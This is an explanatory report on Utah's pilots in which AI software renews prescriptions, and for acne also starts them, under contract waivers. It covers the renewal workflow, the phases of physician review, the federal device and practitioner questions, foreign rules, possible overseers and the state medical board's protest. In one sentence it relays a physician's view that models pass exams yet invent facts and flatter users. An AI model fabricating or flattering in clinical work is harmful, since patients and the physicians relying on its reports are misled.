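# Governing AI systems that prescribe: who oversees them, what physicians review, and when renewal may be automated

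## What AI prescription renewal is and how it came to be allowed

In AI prescription renewal, software decides whether a patient may keep receiving a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. American law reserves that decision for licensed people, mainly physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Utah made an exception in October 2025, when it signed a contract allowing Doctronic's software to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctronic is a New York company that offers medical information through a chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. Three more companies now hold similar contracts, and one of them, Nolla Health, may also issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Physicians check the software's decisions closely at the start, and the state may let each company loosen the checks in stages if the results are good enough. Physicians, companies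 and officials disagree about who should judge those results and how much checking should remain.

### Prescriptions, refills and renewals

A prescription is an order from a licensed prescriber that allows a pharmacist to dispense a named drug to a named patient, at a stated dose and in a stated quantity. It often allows for refills too, which are further supplies that the pharmacist can hand over without going back to the prescriber. Someone with high blood pressure might come away from an appointment with an order for 90 tablets of lisinopril and three refills, enough for about a year at one tablet a day. After the last refill the order is spent, and the patient needs a renewal: a new authorisation to carry on with the same drug. Patients often discover this at the pharmacy counter, and the pharmacist then has to chase the prescriber's office. Doctronic made that point in the proposal attached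 to its contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). (The word "draft" stayed in the title although all the parties signed.)

To write a first prescription, the prescriber has to diagnose the patient and choose a drug and a dose. A renewal keeps those decisions unless something has happened that gives reason to reconsider them. People use the terms loosely, and Utah's officials mostly write "refill" when they mean a renewal in this sense.

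Few dispute that a careful prescriber reassesses the patient, adjusts the dose if necessary, watches for side effects, contraindications and new drug interactions, and makes sure that the drug still works. The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on physician licensing, listed these steps in a letter quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Some drugs, such as the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, also call for regular blood tests. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. The clinician then has to work out whether the drug is the cause.

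Doctronic argued in its proposal that clinicians often do less than this, renewing without any contact with the patient or after a standard set of questions. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the company's example of a person who has taken the same blood pressure drug for two years with no change. The company thinks renewing that prescription takes little clinical judgement, though somebody still has to review and approve it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI Office), which negotiates and monitors the contracts, reasoned similarly in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). When it considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record, it weighed the advantages of access against the information that clinicians routinely have when they renew.

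Whether the software is good enough depends on which of these prescribers it has to match. Software that asks every patient about side effects may well do better than a hurried practice that approves requests in batches, but worse than a physician who knows the patient and has the latest blood results open. Doctronic accepted the more demanding comparison, at least on paper, when it said its questioning mirrors the clinical decision-making that a licensed physician would follow. That description is in tension with its argument that renewal is a repetitive administrative task.

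### Software that advises and software that decides

Most medical software now in use leaves the decision with a clinician. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah's AI Office for the Medical Licensing Board, gives some current examples, including programs that turn conversations during visits into notes and OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from medical evidence while they are with a patient. Other programs flag abnormalities on scans. When one of these programs is wrong, a clinician has a chance to catch the error before it affects treatment.

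An AI prescribing system decides whether to issue a prescription. A renewal is automated if that decision goes to the pharmacy before a human approves it. A physician may still review the case a week later, which can reveal a pattern of errors or allow someone to call the patient, but the patient may already be taking the drug.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in the pilots is issued under the licence of a human physician, who approves it either directly or through a protocol set for the AI system. The name on the prescription does not show which kind of approval was given. When approval comes through a protocol, the physician may never have seen the request. Doctronic's contract covers this case by protecting a clinician from certain state enforcement if their only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber.

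The Doctronic pilot began with review before issue, in which a physician approves or rejects each decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026), the AI Office's parent department, confirmed in April that this was still the arrangement. Early press reports tended to describe the pilot's design as though it were already the practice. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* opened with renewals "without physician involvement", although it later mentioned physicians checking the first prescriptions in each class of drug. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two founders, said doctors were still in the loop, "but the AI is still doing all the work". His description and the department's can both be true, because the software gathers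 the history and proposes an answer, which a physician must approve before the drug is released.

### One request, step by step

The contract between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out the steps of a renewal request, starting with a disclosure on the company's website. Doctronic must tell patients who it is, that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use their data, and how to complain to the AI Office. Patients must acknowledge this before continuing, and must also confirm that they are physically in Utah. At launch, they paid $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

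The patient then opens a free account and verifies their identity through an outside service, probably CLEAR or ID.me, to a federal standard for remote identity checks called IAL2. Among other things, this stops one person from collecting several renewals through several accounts. The patient next submits a photograph of the old prescription label or pill bottle. Image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and compares the name on the label with the verified identity. If it cannot read the label or match the name, the request ends, and the contract provides for technical support by email but not for a clinician.

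A label shows only a past prescription, so Doctronic checks for a more recent one in Surescripts, the network that carries electronic prescriptions and medication histories between American prescribers and pharmacies. If the dose or schedule has changed since the label was printed, the system must escalate the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

The medical questioning comes after these checks and has eight parts:

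1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and route;
2. the condition for which the patient takes it;
3. whether it is working;
4. new side effects or a changed response to the drug;
5. interactions with the patient's other medicines and supplements;
6. recent changes in chronic conditions, new medical events, and whether the patient has had the laboratory tests that the drug requires;
7. allergies;
8. symptoms connected with the drug or the condition.

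The label and the Surescripts record can confirm the first of these and help with the fifth. For most of the rest, the system depends on what the patient reports. The workflow includes no physical examination, and as signed it did not require the original clinician's records, so the AI Office later had to ask whether to require them. The office's slides list "improved" requirements on health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot, so it seems to have found the original requirements incomplete.

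Doctronic's software then compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If it finds a renewal appropriate, the prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy for 30, 60 or 90 days. During the first phase, a physician must approve the prescription before it is sent. The software escalates cases that fall outside the guidelines, look complicated or raise a safety concern. It may renew only drugs on its formulary, the list of permitted drugs attached to the contract. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, the legal category that covers opioids and other drugs with a potential for abuse. Patients can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist sees that the prescription came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

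The clinician who first prescribed the drug takes no part in the renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic leaves it to patients to inform their doctors, though it reports each renewal to Surescripts, from which connected record systems can retrieve it. A doctor who uses the renewal date as a prompt to call the patient in would lose that prompt.

### The problem it is meant to solve

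The argument for the pilots starts with delays in renewing prescriptions. Doctronic gives the example of a patient whose prescription runs out, who cannot get an appointment for three weeks, and who meanwhile skips doses of a drug that prevents strokes or heart attacks. This is plausible in Utah, which is short of clinicians. The company's proposal cites a 2024 newspaper report that all but five of the state's counties lack primary care physicians in at least some areas, and that some counties have no providers at all. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy claims that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. The shortage may get worse. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expected up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035.

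Renewals also take up clinicians' time. The Utah Department of Commerce put them at roughly 80% of all medication activity in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), but did not give a source or define "medication activity." If software handled the simple renewals, physicians could spend that time on patients who need them.

The figures for harm deserve more suspicion. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, put the avoidable cost of patients not taking their medicines at over $100 billion a year in the same announcement, and Pavelle added 125,000 preventable deaths when he spoke to Fierce Healthcare. The proposal gives a range of $100 billion to $300 billion and cites a 2017 article from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These national totals cover missed medication of every kind, including by people who forget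 their tablets or stop because of side effects. Pavelle attributed about 30% of the problem to "friction", in which he included patients who cannot afford the drug. By his estimate, friction would account for about $30 billion of the $100 billion, and faster renewal could save at most the unstated part of that $30 billion that comes from expired prescriptions.

There are other ways to prevent a lapse. An American Medical Association article that Doctronic cites on wasted time describes physicians who save two hours a day, without AI, by renewing long-term prescriptions once a year. Utah has also extended prescribing powers to more professions, including pharmacists, though Doctronic argues that the problems remain. The company was already selling Utah patients a $39 video visit with a physician. A $4 AI renewal saves the patient $35 and the time that visit takes. For somebody on a low income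 with four prescriptions, that is a real gain, but a smaller one than the comparison with a three-week wait suggests.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust evidence of any of these benefits when it reviewed the pilot's first three months, according to its public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough history-taking, but had scheduled most of the outcome measures for later phases. The first phase can't show much about saved labour because a physician has to review every request.

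### From one pilot to four

Utah's legislature created the AI Office in 2024 and let it use an unusual kind of contract, the regulatory mitigation agreement, in which the state agrees not to enforce named rules against one company, for one service and for a limited time. The state's Division of Professional Licensing (the Licensing Division), which enforces the professional rules, must also sign. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that neither state nor federal law technically lets AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements.

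Doctronic proposed the service to the state, and the parties signed an agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The service opened in December, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. Many later accounts date the start to January, including a letter of 20 April from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). In that letter, the board protested that it had learned of the agreement too late. Accounts also differ on how many drugs the formulary includes. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article from *JAMA Health Forum*, puts the number at 192, Fierce Healthcare at 191 and Becker's at 190.

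The second company, Legion Health, is a psychiatry clinic that uses AI alongside its clinicians. Its software may renew only maintenance drugs for stable patients, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. August AI and Nolla Health followed in an announcement of 5 October 2026, summarised in the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI's pilot resembles Doctronic's. Nolla's goes further, because its software scores the severity of a patient's acne from photographs of the face and selects a treatment, so a clinician need not have chosen the drug first. HealthDay (2026) reports that Nolla began offering prescriptions on the day of the announcement. A third company in the same group, Expect Fitness, plans pelvic floor exercises and prescribes no drugs.

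| Company | What its software may prescribe | Dates | Last reported phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 common drugs; no controlled substances | Signed 23–24 October 2025; opened December 2025; first term to 24 October 2026 | First phase, with review before issue (about seven months in) |
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric maintenance drugs such as SSRI antidepressants; no controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics | Signed after Doctronic's agreement, for 12 months; the state's descriptions give no start date | Begins with review before issue; no later phase reported |
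| August AI | Renewals of non-controlled maintenance drugs for stable adults | Announced 5 October 2026; no start date reported | Begins with review before issue |
| Nolla Health | First prescriptions and renewals of eight topical acne medicines | Began 5 October 2026, for one year | Begins with review before issue |

Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase about seven months into the partnership, according to the latest report on its phase, from Fierce Healthcare. The AI Office has changed the requirements for leaving that phase. Previously, 250 prescriptions in total were enough, but now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within the group and with the office's approval. Some of Doctronic's drugs could therefore reach automated renewal well before others.

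It is less clear whether the pilot still has legal cover. Doctronic's contract ran for 12 months from execution, and the last signature is dated 24 October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in an undated FAQ that it must decide whether the pilot continues past October 2026, and that renewal is not automatic. HealthDay's 4 November article mentioned neither an extension nor a closure, so the public record up to that date does not show whether Doctronic's waiver lasted beyond its first year. Without a waiver, the ordinary rule applies again and the software may not renew any prescriptions. The length of any extension is also uncertain. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the office now cites a statute under which it may grant two, so an extended pilot might end in October 2027 or October 2028.

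## Deciding which body has authority over an AI prescriber

American law divides the oversight of medicine between the states and the federal government. Each state decides who may practise by granting, restricting and revoking licences. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell. If a scanner gives a false reading and a radiologist carelessly relies on it, the state can discipline the radiologist and the FDA can act against the manufacturer.

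An AI prescribing system decides whether a patient gets a prescription drug, which is part of practising medicine. It is also a product that a company offers for treating disease, which is roughly how federal law defines a medical device. Doctronic's executives consider their software part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states, according to an Associated Press report published by the Utah broadcaster KSL. Several legal and medical scholars think it is also a device.

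The label matters because licensing authorities assess a person's training and conduct, while device regulators assess evidence about a product, for a stated use, before it goes on sale. If software counts only as medical practice and the state has waived its licensing rules, the software can reach patients without either check.

### What Utah waives and what it leaves in force

The *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), passed as Senate Bill 149 and now chapter 13-72 of the state code, gives Utah the power to waive its rules. A company that wants a regulatory mitigation agreement must show the AI Office that it has the technical expertise and money to run the service, and a plan to monitor and reduce the risks. The scale of the test must suit those risks, and the technology must offer "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh" them.

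That standard is modest, since it doesn't require a clinical trial or any other evidence from patients before a system starts prescribing. The act requires the AI Office to consult the relevant agencies about the terms of an agreement, but lets it decide whether to consult outside experts about the application. The Licensing Division must co-sign the agreement, but the Medical Licensing Board only advises the division, so an agreement can take effect over the board's objections.

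The waiver in Schedule A of Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows the company to use its software to send a pharmacist licensed in the state authorisation to renew a Utah resident's verified prescription. As long as Doctronic complies with the contract, the Licensing Division will not act against it for "unlawful conduct", a category that includes practising without a licence. This protection is in addition to the one for named prescribers.

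Schedule A treats telehealth rules differently, because the software must still meet most of the duties of a human telehealth provider. It meets some of them by definition. For example, Utah accepts that the software has properly documented the patient's history and symptoms if it follows the workflow in Doctronic's proposal. Unlike human providers, the software does not have to create medical records and make them available to the patient. This exemption seems unwise, because the next clinician to see the patient will want to know what the software asked and what the patient answered. The contract gives no reason for it.

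Doctronic must still meet all other requirements in full, including privacy, data protection, cybersecurity and disclosure law. Patients, the State of Utah and any state agency except the Licensing Division can still sue. The waiver doesn't cover the company's other services. Holland & Knight read the three agreements of October 2026 the same way, as giving relief only from state administrative enforcement and leaving the professional standard of care unchanged. Like Doctronic's waiver, August AI's covers nursing, medical, osteopathic and telehealth rules, but it also covers pharmacy rules.

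None of this changes the underlying law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that it cannot rewrite a rule, which is up to the legislature or the responsible agency. The office can end an agreement at any time, for any reason, and must audit the company during the agreement. Its director can also amend Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the Licensing Division. The proposal contains the workflow and the phases of physician review, so the two agencies could loosen the review without a vote by any board.

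### The federal rule that a practitioner must prescribe

Utah's waiver does not affect federal law, which also limits who may prescribe. Section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". *Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2026) explains that the law treats a drug dispensed in any other way as misbranded, and that selling it is a crime. Robert Steinbrook is a physician who directs health research at Public Citizen, a consumer group that has asked Utah to suspend its pilots.

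Federal law lets states decide who holds a licence. This gives Utah its best argument, since every prescription in the pilots goes out under a physician's licence. The argument is sound as long as physicians approve every renewal, because a licensed practitioner has then seen the case and made the decision.

Automated renewal makes it harder to defend, because the physician has approved only a protocol. Utah could point out that American nurses and pharmacists give vaccines under standing orders, where a physician signs one instruction for many patients. But a licensed person still applies that instruction to each patient, and no court appears to have decided whether software can take that person's place.

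If the physician's name isn't enough, the software itself would have to be the "practitioner", and Steinbrook notes that it is unclear whether that word can cover anything other than a human. Even if it can, Utah hasn't licensed the software. It has authorised Doctronic's renewals by contract and agreed not to punish unlicensed practice, and a federal court might not accept that as "licensed by law".

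The U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), or H.R. 238, is a bill that would remove the doubt about the word "practitioner" by including any AI system that has authority to prescribe the drug "pursuant to a statute of the State involved" and that the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised. Doctronic might meet the state condition because Utah signed its contract under a statute, but a court could require a statute that deals with prescribing. Doctronic has announced no FDA clearance, so the bill as written would probably not cover the company's system.

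Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the bill as a sign that the present law is at least unsettled. That is a fair reading, but the bill is weak evidence that AI prescribing is illegal now. The U.S. Congress record says the bill is meant to "clarify" that AI can qualify, and its supporters could use that word even if they think the law already allows it. Its sponsor introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and it was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's page *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

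### The FDA's test for medical software

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. The agency's current reading of the exemption is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the agency intends to apply the law. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all four of these criteria:

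1. it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors;
2. it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
3. it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional;
4. it lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Doctronic's software probably meets the first criterion, because it photographs a pill bottle and not the patient. It easily meets the second, because renewals involve ordinary medical information. Nolla Health's software analyses photographs of the patient, and the guidance gives dermatology as an example of medical imaging, so Nolla's product appears to fail the first criterion however many physicians review its work.

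For Doctronic, the third and fourth criteria are the difficult ones. When a physician reviews renewals before they are issued, the software recommends a renewal and the physician accepts or rejects it, which looks a good deal like decision support. The FDA says that software fails the third criterion if it produces one specific treatment instruction, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a professional to consider.

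With automated renewal, no such professional considers the software's reasons before the patient gets the drug, so on a plain reading the software fails both criteria. Utah's decision to end review before prescriptions are issued would therefore also remove the best argument that the product is exempt from federal regulation. The FDA could go further and treat the software as a device from the start, because device status depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do, and Doctronic has always intended to automate renewals.

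The exemption covers advice to professionals, but Doctronic's software questions patients directly. The FDA notes on its page for the guidance that its existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulatory compliance, describes such software as "generally device territory".

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) also concludes that the pilot's use of AI meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance documents. Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen questioned the pilot's legality in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (summarised by the University of Illinois College of Law in *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program … legal and ethical?*). Steinbrook quotes their view that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device".

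Doctronic says its software practises medicine, but that doesn't settle which body has authority over it. Federal law stops the FDA from interfering when a practitioner chooses to use a legally marketed device. That rule protects practitioners and doesn't excuse a manufacturer from making its product legal to market.

The FDA has taken no public position on whether Doctronic's software needs its permission. Bressman wrote in April that the agency had not commented on the pilot and that, according to the company, the two had not been in contact, though this might soon change. Doctronic's executives later declined to tell the Associated Press whether they had sought permission. An FDA spokesperson told the AP only that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots and "is committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central. *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win*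 (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, says the FDA has not acted because it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, but the agency may simply have chosen not to act.

A company that wants federal permission has a way to get it. DHInsights (2026) reports that UpDoc, a start-up based at Stanford Medicine, announced in June that the FDA had cleared its system, which is built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The system talks to patients with type 2 diabetes and can adjust their doses and order laboratory tests. The law firm McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* calls it the first cleared device in which such a model deals directly with patients. The FDA presumably doesn't count it as a chatbot, since that would contradict the agency's statement to the Associated Press. UpDoc's clearance covers one disease, whereas Doctronic's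 formulary covers many conditions. The clearance also gives the system no right to prescribe under state law, which is partly why McGuireWoods expects such products to go on supporting clinicians.

A White House executive order of December 2025 has added some uncertainty by telling federal agencies to look for state AI laws that impede national AI policy and to consider challenging them. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that the order leaves states in charge of medical practice. Utah's pilot fits the order's deregulatory aims, although the firm thinks the state's reporting duties and other conditions could draw scrutiny. A state that imposed strict new duties on AI prescribers would seem more likely to face a challenge than one that waived existing rules.

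### Countries that require a human prescriber

Some other governments allow only humans to prescribe. In 2022, China's health authorities issued rules on internet diagnosis and treatment that require the physician who sees the patient to write the prescription. The rules bar AI software from taking a physician's place in a consultation and expressly forbid it from generating prescriptions automatically. India's 2020 Telemedicine Practice Guidelines allow AI to help a registered medical practitioner assess a patient, but not to counsel patients or prescribe for them.

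British and European Union law reach a similar result by defining who can prescribe. Under the UK's Human Medicines Regulations 2012, a pharmacist needs a prescription from an "appropriate practitioner", a list that includes doctors, dentists, and nurses and pharmacists with prescribing qualifications. A 2011 EU directive on cross-border care defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession who is entitled to do so, and each member state decides which professions qualify. The EU also regulates software with a medical purpose as a medical device. A company like Doctronic operating in the EU would therefore have to comply with device law and still have a human prescribe.

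A rule of this kind is clear, and it ensures that the decision is made by someone who could lose their licence. But it does little to specify how carefully they must decide. A physician who approves renewal requests in batches, after a few seconds on each, may well comply. A country with a complete ban also cannot find out from its own patients whether automated renewal would be safer than such hurried approval.

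Holland & Knight counts about 40 American states that have legislated on how providers may use AI in clinical care. KSL reports that Texas and Wyoming, like Utah, are waiving rules for AI.

### Five possible overseers

Five kinds of body could plausibly oversee an AI prescriber in the United States. The table describes each as it stands now, except the licensing body, which exists only in proposals.

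| Body | Expertise | Powers | Speed | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing board | Clinical practice and professional discipline | Strong over physicians; only advisory over Utah's pilots | Moderate | Members' profession may lose work to AI |
| AI office with waiver power | AI policy; it must borrow clinical knowledge | Can waive state rules with a partner agency, audit, and end a pilot | Fast | Must promote the technology it checks |
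| FDA | Testing medical products | National; can demand evidence before sale and act against manufacturers | Slower, but one decision covers every state | Promotes innovation; manufacturers' fees help to fund reviews |
| Health system that deploys the tool | Its own patients, records and clinicians | Can restrict the tool or switch it off on its own premises | Immediate | Saves money if the tool replaces labour |
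| New AI licensing body | Could combine clinical and technical staff | Whatever the legislature grants | Years to set up | Depends on its funding and membership |

**Medical licensing boards** have the strongest claim to judge what counts as careful prescribing. Steinbrook argues that they, not commerce departments, should decide when and how AI enters clinical practice. The Utah Medical Licensing Board wanted medical professionals to review every proposal before it took effect, and recommended that the state suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The AI Office and the Licensing Division refused. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June about preserving physician oversight, but could only urge the board to "advocate" for safeguards because the board had no power to impose them.

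Critics of the boards say that physicians are protecting their income. Adam Meier, health policy director at the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, told the Associated Press that the resistance stems mainly from economic fears. The concern has some basis in law. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina dental board, dominated by practising dentists, that had driven non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening business. The court held that the board could not claim the state's immunity from antitrust law because the state was not actively supervising it. A medical board with a veto over AI prescribers could face a similar challenge unless a state official reviewed its decisions.

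But an economic motive doesn't make a clinical objection wrong. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the Utah board, pointed out that Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. One can check that claim without knowing his income. A medical board's greater weakness is that its members, who know how to investigate a colleague, probably don't know how to test whether a software update has changed how a model handles a drug interaction.

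**Utah's AI Office**, by contrast, can negotiate terms for one product, change them in writing and end the pilot without a hearing. The office justifies this approach by arguing that many rules predate the technology and that a supervised trial can show which of them still prevent harm. The act also requires the office to report its findings and any recommended legislation to a legislative committee every year, so that elected politicians can decide what should become permanent.

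The same act directs the office to "encourage responsible deployment" and to study the risks. These aims can conflict when a pilot the office has publicly promoted starts to go badly. Independent evidence would help, but *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* found in March that nobody had planned an independent evaluation of Doctronic's performance. Bressman told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch and was "mostly" taking the company's word. The office has since tightened its procedures. It promises in its FAQ that approved outside evaluators will vet new proposals, and that auditing firms and academic organisations will examine decision logs from Nolla Health and Expect Fitness, whose software may start treatments.

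**The FDA** could require the same evidence nationwide. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, most for narrow tasks such as reading one kind of scan, according to Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. They doubt that the same approach works for generative AI, since a single model can interpret laboratory results, choose doses and advise on a chronic disease. That worry is reasonable for a general medical chatbot but less convincing for a renewal service with a fixed formulary and set of questions, which is about as narrow as generative AI gets.

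Reason argues that the FDA should stay out because tools like Doctronic's can lower costs, widen access and give patients more control. A long review would delay those benefits, which is a reason for the FDA to be quick or proportionate. But the benefits don't show whether the software is safe, which is what the FDA would be trying to find out.

**Health systems** already decide which procedures each of their doctors may perform, and could do the same for software. They hold patients' records, can compare the software's decisions with what happened afterwards, and can switch it off the same day. But a hospital that saves money on each automated renewal would have a reason to be lenient. No health system oversees Doctronic's pilot. The company makes the software, runs the service and employs the physicians who review it. The AI Office has announced agreements with two large health systems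 for future pilots, which may show how well this kind of oversight works.

**A new licensing body** is the most ambitious option, with a federal and a state version. Bressman and colleagues propose the federal version, which treats an AI system much like a new clinician. As described by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the system would first pass technical tests of defined skills, equivalent to board examinations, and then work under supervision in an accredited health system, as a doctor does in residency. Its licence would list the tasks it may perform, the patients it may treat and how independently it may act. The developer would repeat updated tests every year, and a board could put the system on probation or suspend it. The FDA might keep responsibility for the initial assessment, to spare developers 50 separate state applications, while state medical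 boards handled discipline.

Harvard's Center for Health Law and Policy Innovation (CHLPI) adds that the licence would apply to the developer's base model. That complicates the comparison with clinicians, because one company may build the base model, another adapt it for medicine and a third supply extra tools. Any of them can change its part between annual tests, whereas a doctor's abilities rarely change overnight. An editorial in the same journal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called the proposal a clever thought experiment. The two obstacles it identified were deciding who is responsible for the system and finding regulators who understand it.

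Bressman himself wrote in 2026 that passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because models can do well on test questions and still invent facts, flatter the user or give erratic answers in practice. Someone would have to design a licensing exam that measures those failures. Even so, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have endorsed licensing AI, particularly systems that carry out tasks without human supervision, according to another Penn LDI article. Congress has not created the proposed federal board.

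The Cicero Institute wants states to license AI prescribers and has written a template bill for them. KSL reports that many of the bills now before state legislatures follow the template, and it mentions proposals in Iowa and Idaho. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* identifies these as Iowa's HSB 766 and Idaho's House Bill 945. Both bills involve audits and would license AI systems that diagnose or prescribe without human supervision. The article, written about six months after Utah's launch, says lawmakers "advanced" the bills but does not report that either had become law. A state licence would give an AI prescriber a more secure legal basis than Utah's temporary waiver, and could satisfy the state requirement in H.R. 238. It would also let companies look for the state with the easiest audit.

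The American Medical Association, the country's largest physicians' organisation, has focused more on the conditions for AI prescribing than on who should enforce them. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) in January that patients are at risk whenever anyone makes clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight. In remarks that HealthDay reported in November, he said that AI tools that practise alone should meet the same very high standards as humans, and that he didn't think they could. The association's view does not bind regulators, but it amounts to opposing automated renewal under any of the five overseers, at least for now.

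None of the five bodies could do the whole job alone. The FDA is best placed to judge the product, but a state must still decide whether the product may prescribe. Utah's AI Office can reasonably run a short trial while physicians approve every renewal, because the physicians supply the clinical judgement the office lacks and the federal questions are less pressing. Both reasons weaken once renewals are automated.

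Doctronic's contract already makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs and lets the AI Office ask to see them. Manufacturers can also ask the FDA in writing how it would classify a product. Before approving automated renewal for any group of drugs, the office could require Doctronic to produce either an FDA clearance or the FDA's written view that it doesn't need one. This might delay the company by some months, during which patients could keep renewing their prescriptions with a physician's approval.

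## Deciding whether clinicians must sit on the overseeing board

Utah's AI Office and Licensing Division can approve an AI prescriber, relax the checks on it or shut it down without a vote by any physician. An Associated Press story carried by KSL described the overseers of Doctronic's pilot as a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors. The contract and the state's letters mention the two agencies but no such board, so the reporters may have meant the AI Office's staff. The state says medical professionals reviewed the pilot before it opened, but they could only advise.

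### How the dispute unfolded

Zach Boyd, who directs the AI Office, attended the Medical Licensing Board's meeting on 19 March 2026 (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* describes frustrated members, several of whom called the pilot essentially the practice of medicine without a licence. Some worried about particular drugs on Doctronic's list. Boyd told them that individual physicians could not opt out, because the company offers the service directly to patients, who choose whether to use it. Alan Smith, the board's chair, said he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

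The Utah Medical Licensing Board's letter came a month later, dated 20 April. The state's reply gives the same date, but the Associated Press dates the letter to March, possibly confusing it with the meeting that month. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, eight of them physicians and three physician assistants. The three who did not sign were a physician and the two public members, who come from outside medicine.

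The signatories supported the legislature's wish to explore AI, but they objected on clinical grounds that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on an outdated or poorly chosen drug for months or years. They also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients. They did not mention that a physician was still approving every renewal.

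Boyd and Mark Steinagel, who directs the Licensing Division, refused on 21 April to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they wrote that the AI Office consults practising medical specialists on every healthcare agreement, and that several medical professionals had reviewed Doctronic's pilot and suggested a large number of changes, many of which the office adopted. They denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome. In a footnote, they told the board that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting, as Utah's open meetings law intends.

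The state had the better argument about immediate danger to patients, since a physician approved each renewal before the pharmacy received it. Its answer about who had judged the pilot's design was weaker. The directors did not name the reviewers or say whether the reviewers had recommended going ahead, and the department did not immediately respond when KUER asked what they had concluded. The office has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including a heart-rhythm drug. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers missed the risk or raised it and the office disagreed.

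The board corrected its procedural mistake on 21 May, when the nine members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Both public members were present and explained why they had not signed in April, but the minutes leave out their reasons. They may have objected to how the board wrote the letter rather than to its content, which would fit with their votes to ratify it.

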